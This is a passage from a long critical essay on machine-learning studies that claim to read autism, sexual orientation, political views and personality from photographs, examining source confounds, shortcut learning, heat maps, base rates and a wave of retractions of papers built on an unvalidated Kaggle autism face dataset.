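| Severe or milder, by SRS-2 | Psychiatry recruits only | 556 | 0.44 (0.38–0.50) |

Performance fell sharply once the difference in source was gone, as it should if that difference had produced the perfect score. The models did moderately well on one scale and no better than guessing on the other.

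This doesn't prove that the first result was an artifact, because the severity tasks were harder in other ways. The ADOS-2 scores averaged 7.0 with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the cutoff was 8, so many children in opposite classes must have differed by only a point or two. The SRS-2 labels may be noisy, since Kim and colleagues suggest that a caregiver's answers, given in a few dozen minutes, reflect severity less accurately than a professional's assessment. A condition can also cause a physical sign that doesn't vary with its severity, much as a blood test can detect an infection without showing how ill the patient feels.

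The severity models also had fewer pictures, but this is a weaker explanation for their results. Four-year-olds must have been a small part of a sample with an average age of nearly eight, and the autism models scored perfectly on them alone. Those models therefore needed few examples to learn whatever they used. A subtler signal of severity could still need many more.

### What a heat map leaves out

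Kim and colleagues made heat maps, which score each region of a picture by how much it contributes to a network's output. They then blacked out the least important 5% of each picture, then another 5%, and so on, testing the models at each step. In their results they report no notable drop in AUROC even with 95% of the image removed, but in their discussion they report an AUROC of 1.00 from 10% of the image. The remaining patch contained the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. For severity on the ADOS-2, by contrast, the models needed 70% of the image to reach an AUROC of 0.70.

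Kim and colleagues take the importance of the optic disc as support for a biological explanation. The disc's area correlates with the thickness of the nerve-fiber layer, which earlier studies had found to be thinner in autism. That is a fair hypothesis, but the heat map can't confirm it, because it shows where the useful pixels are but doesn't show which property of those pixels the network uses.

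The pictures were 224 pixels square, so 5% of one is about 2,500 pixels, or a 50-by-50 patch. A patch that size can show the shape of an optic disc, but it can also show the camera's color balance, focus and noise, which affect the whole picture. The disc is bright and has a clear edge, so differences in exposure or sharpness may be easiest to detect there. A network that used those differences could produce the same heat map as one that used the disc's anatomy.

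The erasure test is also weak because the networks' own heat maps determine which pixels survive, so the outline of the surviving patch could differ between the two groups and help reveal the label. Blacking out the disc and keeping the rest would be more informative. If the score stayed at 1.00, and small patches from elsewhere on the retina did equally well, the information would be spread across the picture, as one would expect if it came from a camera or file format. If the score collapsed without the disc, anatomy would be more plausible, though a camera or file-format trace that is strongest in bright areas could cause the same collapse.

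In another check that came close to settling the matter, Kim and colleagues gave the models 962 photographs of diseased eyes from a public collection and measured how uncertain the predictions were. The average uncertainty was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.01 for the hospital's own test pictures. They took this to mean that the models can recognize unfamiliar cases. But the public pictures differed from the hospital's in both eye health and source, and either could have caused the uncertainty. The public collection also had 38 pictures of healthy eyes, which the team left out because its own data already included people with typical development. Those 38 would have been the most useful, for the same reason as the third set of faces in the criminality experiment. If the models had been just as unsure about healthy eyes from elsewhere, or had called many of them autistic, source would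 have been the likely explanation.

### One hospital, two departments

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using a single hospital may limit how far their findings generalize, but they argue that it controlled variation from different photography settings. One group came from seven months of recruitment in psychiatry, and the other from more than fifteen years of an eye department's records. Hospitals replace cameras, update software and change staff over such a period, so using one hospital does little to make the pictures alike. The defense would be good if the same staff had photographed both groups with the same equipment over the same months.

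Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, measured how strong such traces can be. They studied photoacoustic imaging, in which a laser heats tissue slightly and sensors record the ultrasound it gives off. Four machines of the same model had their own "fingerprints", such as patterns of noise, differences in laser energy and streaks from faulty sensors. The team then applied five kinds of correction to remove these differences from images of 295 people's calves, made with two of the machines. A network could still identify which machine had made an image, with an AUROC of 1.0. On patches with about 1% of the original area, it scored 0.98 with all six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with only one.

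Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs, and varied the correlation between machine and diagnosis in the training data. With groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.5 means that one machine imaged three quarters of the patients and a quarter of the healthy people. A network trained at that correlation did well on test images with the same correlation, but its AUROC fell when the correlation in the test images was weaker or reversed. Some bias was visible even at a training correlation of 0.25. When the training correlation was perfect, the network's predictions depended only on the machine.

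The correlation between department and label in the Korean data is also perfect. Nothing in training favors the harder of two ways to predict the same label, and Bender and colleagues found the disease much harder to detect than the machine, with an AUROC of about 0.77 against 1.0. Their images are very different from retinal photographs, and their two machines were slightly different versions of the same model, so these figures can't be applied to the Seoul data. They do show that, even after visible artifacts are removed, a tiny part of an image can be enough to identify the machine. The team also warns that a single machine can cause the same problem if researchers enroll the groups one after the other, because sensors wear out and technicians update the software.

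Heat maps were more useful in this experiment. As the correlation grew stronger, the highlighted areas moved toward the edges of the image and the region above the skin, where there is no tissue and so no disease. Highlights there expose a shortcut, though a model may also be using one when its map highlights a plausible place, such as the optic disc.

### Tests on pictures from elsewhere

The usual check is an external test, on pictures from a new source. The best-known example comes from chest X-rays early in the COVID-19 pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, studied networks whose positive and negative training X-rays came from different collections. The networks looked accurate on new X-rays from the same collections but did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, because they had learned to rely on something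 easier to detect than the disease. This failure is not evidence against the disease or its labels, since COVID-19 can show up in the lungs.

In *From Canon to Nikon*, Tang (2026) trained classifiers on retinal photographs from one make of camera and tested them on photographs from another, using a Brazilian collection of 8,524 patients. Diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes, was as easy to detect on the new camera as on the old, with AUROCs of 0.946 and 0.940. The AUROC for hypertensive retinopathy, which is caused by high blood pressure, fell from 0.864 to 0.690. For hemorrhage it fell from 0.804 to 0.569, though with wide margins of error.

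All of Tang's training pictures came from the Canon, so the model could not have learned to infer the labels from the camera. The drops must have other causes, possibly image quality, since specialists judged 18.6% of the Nikon pictures inadequate, against 8.8% of the Canon ones. A drop in an external test is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than it may seem. The diabetic retinopathy result, however, shows that a real signal in the retina can survive a change of camera. If autism is as plain in the retina as an AUROC of 1.00 implies, a model should still detect it when the camera changes.

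Severance Hospital may already have the photographs needed for a sharper test. Kim and colleagues excluded people with psychiatric disorders, including autism, from the control group, so the eye department's records probably include some autistic children who came for eye care. A model that detects autism should flag those children, whereas one that detects which department took the photograph should classify them as typical. The reverse test would need typically developing children photographed in the same way as the psychiatry department's recruits.

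### Faces from autism websites

The collection of faces has a more basic problem. Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, assembled it in 2019 and posted it on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing machine learning data. He took photographs of children from "websites devoted to the subject of autism", according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. The control pictures came from all over the internet, as Tim Kersjes, head of research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, explains in Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026).

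The 2,936 photographs, half labeled autistic and half not, came without clinical histories. Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at Oxford, told The Transmitter that no one could confirm whether any of the children had autism without identifying each of them. A page about autism might well show an autistic child's sibling or a child model. The control labels are no more reliable, since a child pictured on some other website may be autistic.

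Papers that used the collection still reported high scores. *Identification of Autism in Children Using Static Facial Features* (Mujeeb Rahman and Subashini, 2022), which its journal has since retracted, reported an AUROC of 0.966. It described the pictures as showing children diagnosed with autism, but also noted that the dataset had no clinical history. In an earlier study, which the same journal has apparently also retracted, a model labeled 90.67% of the test pictures correctly.

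Some of this accuracy could have come from sex alone. Boys outnumbered girls by about three to one among the pictures labeled autistic, while the other group had roughly equal numbers. A program that called every boy autistic and every girl typical would have correctly labeled about 75% of the first group and 50% of the second, or 62.5% overall. Much of the rest could have come from how the websites chose their pictures. Bishop points out that the children's poses, expressions and lighting varied a great deal, which would make any real facial difference harder to detect. This holds if the variation is unrelated to the label, but if autism websites tend to choose a certain kind of picture, the variation makes the labels easier to predict. An accuracy of 90% on such varied pictures is a reason to suspect that they do.

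The hypothesis behind this research is respectable. Gail Alvares, an autism researcher in Australia, told The Transmitter that a fetus's face and brain develop at about the same time, so differences in one might reflect differences in the other. Studying this takes a large set of carefully controlled photographs, taken with consent, of children with and without a confirmed diagnosis. Alvares and Bishop both say that facial features can't be used to diagnose autism.

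The autistic labels in the Korean study come from clinical diagnoses, so if its networks took a shortcut, the team can photograph more children under matched conditions and train again. Matched photography would not fix Piosenka's collection, because its labels record which sort of website a picture came from. Testing a classifier trained on it with new, properly diagnosed children would show whether the classifier had learned anything useful, but the original accuracy figures would remain uninterpretable. More than a dozen papers on predicting blood type from fingerprints may have a worse problem. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports that the images they relied on seem never to have included blood types.

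### The retractions

Kaggle had removed Piosenka's dataset by May 2022 for violating its terms of service, but Piosenka put the files on Google Drive and other users posted copies. The pseudonymous research-integrity blogger Smut Clyde (2026) reports in *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* that one copy grew to 3,374 images. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite some version of the dataset.

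Springer Nature began retracting papers in November 2025 and identified 38 publications, nearly all of which it had retracted by March 2026. PLOS One retracted two more papers in December 2025. In *Retraction* (2025), the notice on a paper about detecting autistic children's emotions, the editors write that nobody appears to have validated the diagnoses. The paper's authors replied that they had used the Kaggle data in good faith and had followed what they took to be standard practice in computer science. Good faith may clear them of misconduct, but it does not validate the labels. The editors give the same grounds for retraction in the second notice, also titled *Retraction* (2025), on a paper about diagnosis from faces.

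Further notices followed in 2026:

- In March, Elsevier published *Removal notice to “Leveraging hybrid model of ConvNextBase and LightGBM* (2026).
- In May, Frontiers retracted a paper on classifying faces, in *Retraction* (2026), and one on robot-assisted therapy, in *Retraction* (2026).
- In August, Wiley and the Institution of Engineering and Technology published *RETRACTION* (2026), on a comparison of face classifiers, and the journal *Bioengineering* published *RETRACTED* (2026), on a paper by Alam, Rashid and colleagues.
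- In October, *Brain Sciences* retracted Mujeeb Rahman and Subashini's paper, in *RETRACTED* (2026), and one by Akter, Ali and colleagues, in *RETRACTED* (2026). Both sets of authors disagreed.

With two papers that Wiley retracted in 2023 after an unrelated investigation, these add up to 49, assuming that Springer Nature has finished its 38 retractions. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, because other journals may have acted too and the seven notices from 2026 describe the datasets concerned without naming them. The count also leaves out 25 articles to which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers attached expressions of concern, which warn readers without retracting the article. As of March 2026, dozens of other papers that used the collection carried no warning.

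## Sexual orientation and political views from faces

In research on sexual orientation and political views, the people in the photographs supply the labels. A man on a dating site who says he is looking for a man has said something fairly definite, and he usually has good reason to tell the truth. The label covers only part of sexual orientation, because attraction, identity and behavior don't always match. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell surveyed 8,000 Americans for *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* About 6% called themselves gay or lesbian, but 10% of the men and 20% of the women reported some attraction to their own sex. Still, each of these questions has an answer, so a classifier that predicts the answer to one of them is predicting something real. The dispute is over which features of the photographs the classifier uses.

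### A dating site and a theory about hormones

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University collected 35,326 photographs of white men and women from a US dating site for their 2018 paper, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images*. About half the pictures showed people seeking a partner of the same sex. Wang and Kosinski ran each picture through VGG-Face, a network built to recognize individuals, which turns a face into a list of about 4,000 numbers. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict from those numbers which sex the person was seeking.

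With one photograph per person, the AUROC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, and with five it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges scored 0.61 and 0.54. Gay and straight users had posted their pictures on the same site, so a picture's source didn't indicate its label, whereas it could have in the studies of criminality.

Wang and Kosinski linked their result to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that unusual exposure to male hormones in the womb affects both sexual orientation and the face. In their averaged pictures, gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and lesbians differed from straight women in the opposite direction. A model given only the outline of the face scored 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women, and few people can change the shape of their jaw by grooming. They wrote that the results gave "strong support" to the theory, in a passage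 quoted in The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality*.

To infer a role for hormones from the AUROC, one has to accept that the model used the real shape of the face and that hormones produced that shape. Wang and Kosinski had photographs and dating preferences, which bear on the first claim but provide very little evidence about the second.

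### Makeup, glasses and the angle of a selfie

Agüera y Arcas and his coauthors noticed differences in grooming in the same averaged pictures. The straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow and the lesbian did not, while the gay man had glasses and a fainter beard than the straight man. They ran a survey with 77 yes/no questions, and the answers matched what they saw. Men attracted only to women were 35% more likely than other men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and 75% more likely among those under 31. Women attracted to women wore glasses more often than straight women, though both groups reported sight problems at about the same rate. Among women under 40, more of the straight women wore contact lenses.

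Some of these answers are evidence against the hormonal explanation. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men's faint beards might come from low exposure to male hormones before birth. But in the survey, same-sex attracted men in their forties had as much facial hair as other men, which fits fashion better than biology. Wang and Kosinski had also noted that straight men's faces were darker and that testosterone can darken skin. The survey found that straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors, which can also darken skin.

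Grooming can't easily explain a difference in jaws, but the position of the camera can. A selfie taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, and one taken from above does the reverse. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women high, while gay men and lesbians shoot from directly in front. The averaged pictures fit this, since the nostrils show more clearly in the straight man than in the gay man, and less clearly in the straight woman than in the lesbian.

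The output of VGG-Face, a network trained to recognize people, still contains some information about facial expression and head direction. Ideally it wouldn't, because the network has to match a person's smiling and serious pictures. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, trained a classifier on this output to tell happy faces from neutral ones, and it was right 92% of the time. Another classifier identified the faces turned to the right among 576 test images without a mistake.

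The survey also provided a baseline for the accuracy figures. For a randomly chosen pair of one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither do, is right 63% of the time. A model using seven questions about presentation, including long hair, lipstick and working outdoors, was right 70% of the time, compared with 71% for Wang and Kosinski's network. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time, even though lesbians in the survey were about twice as likely as straight women to be over 5 feet 9 inches.

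Presentation could therefore explain the network's score for women, but as with any partial-input baseline, the network may have used something else. The seven-question model also covers only women, and the network did better on men. Some of the questions were about things that a cropped picture of a face doesn't show.

### Twenty-five colored squares

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, repeated the work with 20,910 new photographs of people aged 18 to 35 from many countries. One model used VGG-Face, and a second used only distances between landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes. For a third, Leuner shrank each face to a grid of five by five colored pixels, which removed the shape of every feature.

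| AUROC from one photograph | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, deep network | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Leuner, deep network | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner, facial landmarks | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner, 25 colored squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The photographs again predicted the labels, but men, who had been easier to classify than women, were now harder. The eyes were the most predictive feature, and the outline of the face, which Wang and Kosinski had used to argue for a biological cause, was now among the least predictive. If hormones before birth caused these differences, the results should not depend so much on which dating sites the photographs came from, although Leuner's subjects were also younger and more ethnically varied.

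The colored squares did about as well as the landmarks and came within five points of the full network. Brightness and color therefore carry a good deal of information about the label. Leuner's suggested causes for the color difference include makeup, studio lighting, editing and the way different websites compress pictures.

The last of these is a serious problem for the thesis. The first dating site had too few gay users, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for gay women. These two sites supplied more than 90% of the gay-labeled pictures that Leuner downloaded, while every straight-labeled picture came from the first site. A model could do well by detecting the site, or differences in ethnicity if the sites drew users from different countries. Testing the trained models only on pictures from the first site would have helped separate these explanations.

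*Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (Dawei Wang, 2022) gives a cleaner result for degraded pictures, using images uploaded to a dating website. Gay men's pictures were brighter on average than straight men's. Wang masked the pictures until only a thin border of background remained, and the border still predicted sexual orientation better than chance, which facial structure cannot explain. Three numbers giving the brightness of the red, green and blue channels also predicted it better than chance.

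Leuner also ran tests that seem to favor the other side. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell had each posed for two portraits, one matching a straight stereotype and one matching a gay stereotype, by changing their glasses, the camera angle and their facial hair or makeup. All three of Leuner's models gave both portraits of each person the same label. Leuner puts the probability of this by chance at 1 in 512 and concludes that such changes don't affect the models.

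Six photographs of three people are too few to support that conclusion. The 1 in 512 figure is correct only if each model labels every portrait by an independent coin toss, but two pictures of the same person have much in common besides facial structure. The colored-squares model also passed the test, although it can't detect the shape of a nose or a jaw. Leuner points out that it may have benefited from the similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes in each pair. A label changes only when the score crosses the threshold, so new glasses could have changed the score a lot without changing the label.

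The controls for glasses and beards used more data. When Leuner balanced the training pictures so that half the men in each group had facial hair, the AUROC was 0.67, almost the same as before. Balancing glasses gave the same figure, so neither beards nor glasses alone explain the result for men. The difference in glasses was largest among women (20% of gay women wore them, against 4% of straight women), but Leuner couldn't run the glasses test for them because too few straight women wore any. Correlations between orientation and the angle of the head were weak, at most 0.16. But Leuner had already excluded pictures taken from steep angles, and among those left, straight women still favored a higher camera, as the selfie explanation predicts.

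Questions also remain about the original data. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman passed on an anonymous reanalysis of the files that Wang and Kosinski had posted. When the reanalysts shuffled the order of the records and repeated the published selection procedure, they got AUROCs below 0.57. They also couldn't reproduce the published numbers of gay men and women. Gelman had not checked their work and warned that there might be an explanation nobody had thought of. Wang and Kosinski had altered the posted data slightly to protect people's identities, but small alterations should not have so large an effect. Leuner and Dawei Wang give independent reasons to think dating photographs do predict orientation, so the reanalysis mainly casts doubt on the size of the original figures.

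### Taking gaydar out of its setting

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) argue in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* that the research misunderstands what it set out to measure. "Gaydar" means noticing the signals that gay people send one another while staying inconspicuous to everyone else. These signals include voice, dress, posture and the place where two people meet. The experiments instead use cropped photos of faces, half of them of gay people, and allow only two answers.

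They object that removing the setting also removes the explanation. People on a dating site want the right people to notice them, and a trimmed beard may help. Wang and Kosinski also tested their classifier on about 900 men from Facebook, selected partly for liking pages such as "I love being gay", so these men were open about their orientation. A researcher who treats their pictures as neutral records of faces will tend to look for a biological cause of something the men did on purpose.

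The even split between gay and straight faces also hides the base-rate problem that Wu and Zhang raised about criminals. Gelman and his coauthors suppose that 4% of adults are gay and that a classifier is right about 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person it flags is gay is then:

(0.04 × 0.9) / (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 27%

Even a classifier that identified every gay person would have to classify about 96% of straight people correctly for half of the people it flagged to be gay.

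The actual classifiers are much weaker than the one in the example. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in the two groups, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.81 can correctly classify about 73% of each group, but only about 10% of the men it flagged as gay would be gay. Raising the threshold so that it wrongly flagged just 1% of straight men would increase that share to about 37%, but the classifier would then miss about 86% of gay men.

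Still, a group that is 27% gay has almost seven times the average share of gay people. A government that wanted to persecute gay people might find such a list useful and not care about the straight people on it, so the privacy worry that Wang and Kosinski gave as their motive remains valid.

Gelman and colleagues are right that context matters for explaining a signal, but researchers need to standardize presentation to find out whether faces carry information apart from it. For sexual orientation, the results from human judges conflict. Agüera y Arcas and his coauthors cite several studies in which people did no better than chance with well-controlled pictures. Gelman and his coauthors describe one in which 24 students were right 60% of the time about faces without glasses or jewelry, though expressions could still vary. Political views have been tested more carefully.

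### Students with their hair tied back

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation*, used photographs of 591 people recruited at a private American university. Participants wore black T-shirts, removed their jewelry, makeup and facial hair, pulled back their hair, and sat up straight with relaxed faces in front of the same camera. They also answered five questions about their voting and political views. Their answers were very consistent with one another, so the label was reliable as well as fairly clear.

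A recognition network turned each face into 256 numbers. Kosinski and his coauthors removed from the political scores whatever age, gender and ethnicity could predict. They then predicted each person's remaining score from the 256 numbers, using a model trained on everyone else. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was .22, with a 95% interval from .15 to .30. Squaring the correlation shows that the predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation in the remaining scores.

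They then applied a version of the model to official portraits of 3,401 politicians from the United States, Britain and Canada. It predicted whether a politician's party was liberal or conservative with a correlation of .13, which corresponds to identifying the conservative in about 57% of liberal–conservative pairs. The correlation was lowest in Britain, at .08. This is a useful external test because the model had no chance to learn how politicians pose. But politicians are an odd sample because voters on the right may prefer candidates who look conservative, which would make politicians' faces differ by party more than their voters' faces do.

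The human result is weaker than it looks. Kosinski and colleagues report in their abstract that human raters could also predict political orientation, with a correlation of .21. That is the highest of 15 correlations, one for each number of ratings averaged per face, from one to 15. It comes from averaging 11 ratings for each of just 145 faces. With 13 ratings the correlation was .02, on even fewer faces, and a single rating also gave .02. Averaging 11 ratings can multiply the correlation for a single rating by at most the square root of 11, about 3.3, as long as the raters' errors don't tend to cancel, which would raise .02 to about .07. Either the single-rating figure is too low by chance or the .21 is too high, and the second seems more likely because the abstract gives the highest of the 15 figures.

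### Why 60% and 72% are hard to compare

An earlier study had reported much higher accuracy with ordinary profile pictures. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, used pictures of 1,085,795 people on Facebook and a dating site. In the largest sample, American dating-site users, the classifier picked out the conservative in 72% of liberal–conservative pairs. When both people in a pair had the same age, gender and ethnicity, this fell to 68%. (The abstract gives 69%, but the matched results for the four samples were 68%, 68%, 65% and 71%.)

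Comparing the two studies requires converting the correlation of .22 into the percentage of liberal-conservative pairs that the model would order correctly. If political scores and predictions follow normal curves and the median separates liberals from conservatives, the average liberal and the average conservative differ by 2 × 0.80 × 0.22, or about 0.35 standard deviations, on the predicted score. The difference between two randomly chosen members of these groups has a standard deviation of about 1.39. Dividing 0.35 by 1.39 gives 0.25, and a standard normal variable falls below 0.25 about 60% of the time. The model would therefore order about 60% of pairs correctly, or between 57% and 64% over the whole interval. This conversion is rough because the real scores leaned heavily liberal.

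By a rough estimate, most of the eight-point gap between the 2021 study's 68% and the 2024 study's 60% comes from who was left out of the comparison, rather than from hairstyles, smiles and camera angles. The 2021 study left out centrists and people who didn't know their views. On the dating site, only 27% of users counted as conservative and 23% as liberal. If the 2024 study had compared only its most conservative quarter with its most liberal quarter, the same correlation of .22 would have given about 66%.

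The 2021 classifier also had vastly more faces to learn from, which should have helped it, and it could use expressions and poses that the laboratory study had removed. Kosinski tested some of these features and found that head position alone gave 58% accuracy on Facebook, expression 57%, and all the measured features together 59%, against 73% for the full classifier. These features leave much of the classifier's accuracy unexplained, but he measured only a few, and crudely, and he concedes in the 2021 paper that better measures might account for the whole effect. In PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces*, Kosinski said that much of the signal in profile pictures probably comes from choices the person pictured made, and that the laboratory result surprised him.

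### What might be left in a clean face

The 2024 result is good evidence that faces still carry some information about political orientation after makeup, jewelry and smiles are removed. Kosinski and his coauthors looked for that information among the white participants. Conservatives tended to have slightly larger lower faces, with a correlation of .14, but skin color, eye color and measured expression did not predict orientation. The researchers also covered parts of the pictures and found that the predictions depended on the eyes, eyebrows and mouth corners, and hardly at all on the background or hair.

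Some self-presentation may have remained in the photos, because the protocol removed makeup but had no step for plucked eyebrows. Ancestry may also have contributed to the predictions. The study recorded ethnicity only as "Caucasian" or not, and families from different parts of Europe may differ in both their faces and their politics. Kosinski and his coauthors repeated the analysis on the white participants alone, but that can't rule out ancestry as an explanation.

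A stable feature isn't necessarily inborn, either. The 2024 paper describes three ways faces and politics could become linked. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until that person's outlook changes to match. Genes or a childhood environment may affect both. Or politics may go with habits, such as smoking or diet, that slowly change the face. The study doesn't test these explanations against each other. If habits were the main cause, the link should strengthen with age, and Kosinski and his coauthors suggest that their participants were too young for it to have developed much. As a rough check, the correlation among politicians was .10 for those born before 1941, .18 for those born in the 1940s and .15 for those born after 1967. This shows no steady trend, though their portraits were taken at different ages.

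## Personality scores from LinkedIn photographs

Psychologists often describe personality by five traits, the "Big Five": openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and low moods). The scores usually come from a questionnaire. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) instead scored about 96,000 graduates of American MBA programs from their LinkedIn photographs. These "Photo Big 5" scores predict graduates' pay, their career moves and the rank of their school. The figures below come from the paper's March 2025 version.

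Every participant in Kosinski's laboratory study had answered questions about politics, so the team could compare each prediction with an answer. The MBA graduates took no personality test, as is acknowledged in Knowledge at Wharton, which is published by the business school of two of the researchers. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* complained that nobody had checked whether the graduates' scores were accurate. The evidence that the scores measure personality therefore comes from the graduates' careers and from a different group of people, on whom other researchers developed the algorithm.

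### The algorithm and its questionnaire

For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020), Kachur, Osin and colleagues recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through advertisements on social networks. The volunteers answered 75 questions about themselves and uploaded photographs of their faces. The researchers asked for a neutral expression, good lighting and no makeup. After screening, they had 31,367 pictures of 12,447 people. One neural network turned each face into 128 numbers that help tell people apart, and a second learned to predict the five questionnaire scores from those numbers.

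These labels are better suited to the claim than those of most earlier systems, which learned to predict what raters thought of a face, as Anselmi (2019) points out. But the predictions were weak. Among the 505 men and 740 women held back for testing, the correlation between predicted and questionnaire scores ranged from .14, for openness in women, to .36, for conscientiousness in men. The average was .243, so the predictions accounted for about 6% of the variation in questionnaire scores. If two people are chosen at random, a prediction of that strength identifies the one with more of the trait 58% of the time, compared with about 62% for the best-predicted trait and about 54% for the worst. Kachur and colleagues themselves say that the method can hardly replace ordinary tests.

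Guenzel and colleagues used an updated version of the algorithm, trained on 128,453 people, but the accuracy they quote is that of the original. They also applied it to a different kind of picture, since many people smile on LinkedIn. To check whether smiling changed the scores, they ran the algorithm on laboratory photographs of people posing with various expressions and found that the scores were stable between neutral and smiling faces.

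### What the scores predict

The pay figures are predictions too. Revelio Labs, the company that supplied the LinkedIn data, estimates pay from a person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two graduates who match on all of these get the same estimate, even if their employer pays them differently. The photo scores therefore predict what sort of job people got, but can't predict whether they negotiated a better salary for it.

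Guenzel and colleagues weighted the five scores by how well each predicted pay, then compared the fifth of graduates with the most "desirable" combination with the fifth who had the least. "Desirable" means only that the combination goes with higher pay in this sample. In their first post-MBA job, men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth, and the gap for women was 11.8%. The gaps shrank to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women when the team controlled for race, age, school, attractiveness (as scored by another algorithm) and features of the picture such as blur, glasses, facial expression and signs of editing.

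Some gap would appear even if the scores were meaningless, because the method fits the weights to the pay data. Given how much pay varies in this sample, five columns of random numbers would produce a gap of about 1% for men and 2% for women. The reported gaps are clearly larger, so the photographs carry some information about careers.

The same problem is worse in a smaller test. The team also had grades and admission-test scores for up to 1,100 graduates of top programs. Controlling for these barely changed the pay gap, which was 22% for men and about 16% for women, and the team concluded that the photo scores capture something other than academic ability. But if 700 of the graduates were men and 400 were women, and their pay varied as much as in the main sample, random scores would produce gaps of about 12% for men and 15% for women, which for women is roughly the gap the team found.

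A comparison with attractiveness also makes the photo scores look better than they should. One standard deviation of attractiveness goes with 1.4% more pay for men, which Guenzel and colleagues call substantially smaller than the 4.3% for personality. But the 4.3% is the difference between the top and bottom fifths, whose averages are 2.8 standard deviations apart on a bell curve. Over that same distance, attractiveness goes with 2.8 × 1.4%, or 3.9%, more pay.

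### Other routes from a face to a salary

A score that predicts pay has predictive validity for pay, but it may lack construct validity as a measure of personality. Many features of a photograph could predict pay without reflecting the sitter's personality.

Attractiveness is the obvious alternative explanation. The team controlled for it using an algorithm's rating, but that rating is an imperfect measure of how attractive employers find someone, and the five personality scores can pick up whatever it misses. Social class is another possible explanation. Wealthy parents can pay for straight teeth and a good photographer and also provide useful connections, but none of the controls measures family background.

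The career may also affect the picture. Software that estimates age from faces puts the men at 34 on average in their LinkedIn photographs, but they were about 30 when they finished their MBAs. Many of the photographs must therefore be newer than the first job whose pay they "predict". A firm that pays well may send its staff to a professional photographer, and controlling for blur would remove only part of the resulting difference in photo quality.

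Finally, employers may react to the face itself. *Hiring bias against transgender women depends on both identity and appearance* (Dolan, 2026) describes a field experiment with more than 10,000 job applications in Germany. Trans women with male-coded facial features got about 10% fewer positive responses, even if they had not disclosed that they were trans. This specific prejudice may have little to do with MBA graduates, but the experiment shows that a face can change how employers respond, and any feature they like or dislike will predict pay.

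Guenzel and colleagues suggest three mechanisms that would connect faces to actual personality: genes, hormones and the effect of other people's reactions. All three are familiar from the research on sexual orientation and political views. The team leaves testing them to other researchers. Even if all three operate in the graduates, they could account for little of the link with pay.

The best evidence that the photo scores measure personality is that some of the results match those of questionnaire studies. In those studies, conscientious people do better in education and extraverts somewhat worse, and the photo scores predict school rank in the same directions for both sexes. People who score high on agreeableness and conscientiousness also tend to change jobs less often, whether the scores come from questionnaires or photographs. This is the kind of network of relationships that Cronbach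 and Meehl asked for, and attractiveness alone would not obviously produce it. But the matches are few, and other results are harder to interpret. Higher photo scores for agreeableness are associated with a better school for men and a worse one for women, and higher photo scores for conscientiousness are associated with faster pay growth for men and slower growth for women.

Giving similar graduates a personality questionnaire would test whether personality could explain the whole pay gap. If a photo score correlates about .24 with a trait, and predicts pay only because it measures that trait, the trait must predict pay about four times as strongly as the photo score does. For men, the 4.3% pay gap between the top and bottom fifths of photo scores would imply a gap of about 18% between the top and bottom fifths of questionnaire scores. If the questionnaire gap were much smaller, the rest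 of the link between photo scores and pay would have to come from something else in the photographs.

### Stable scores

For 273 graduates, the team had both a LinkedIn photograph and a school directory photograph taken, on average, eight years earlier. When they used the directory score to predict the LinkedIn score, the slopes for the five traits ranged from .57 to .69. A person's score was therefore fairly stable across different cameras, and often across a change from black and white to color. This is good evidence of reliability, but the stability could come from attractiveness, ancestry or jaw shape, which also persist over eight years.

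Guenzel and colleagues add that the slopes rise to between .93 and .96 when they force the fitted line through zero. This adds nothing. The scores run from 0 to 1 and cluster around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If someone shuffled the directory photographs, so that each was paired with a stranger's LinkedIn picture, the expected slope would be:

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.12²) ≈ .95

A line through zero has to pass near the middle of the cloud of points, so its slope is near 1 even if the scores from the two photographs are unrelated.

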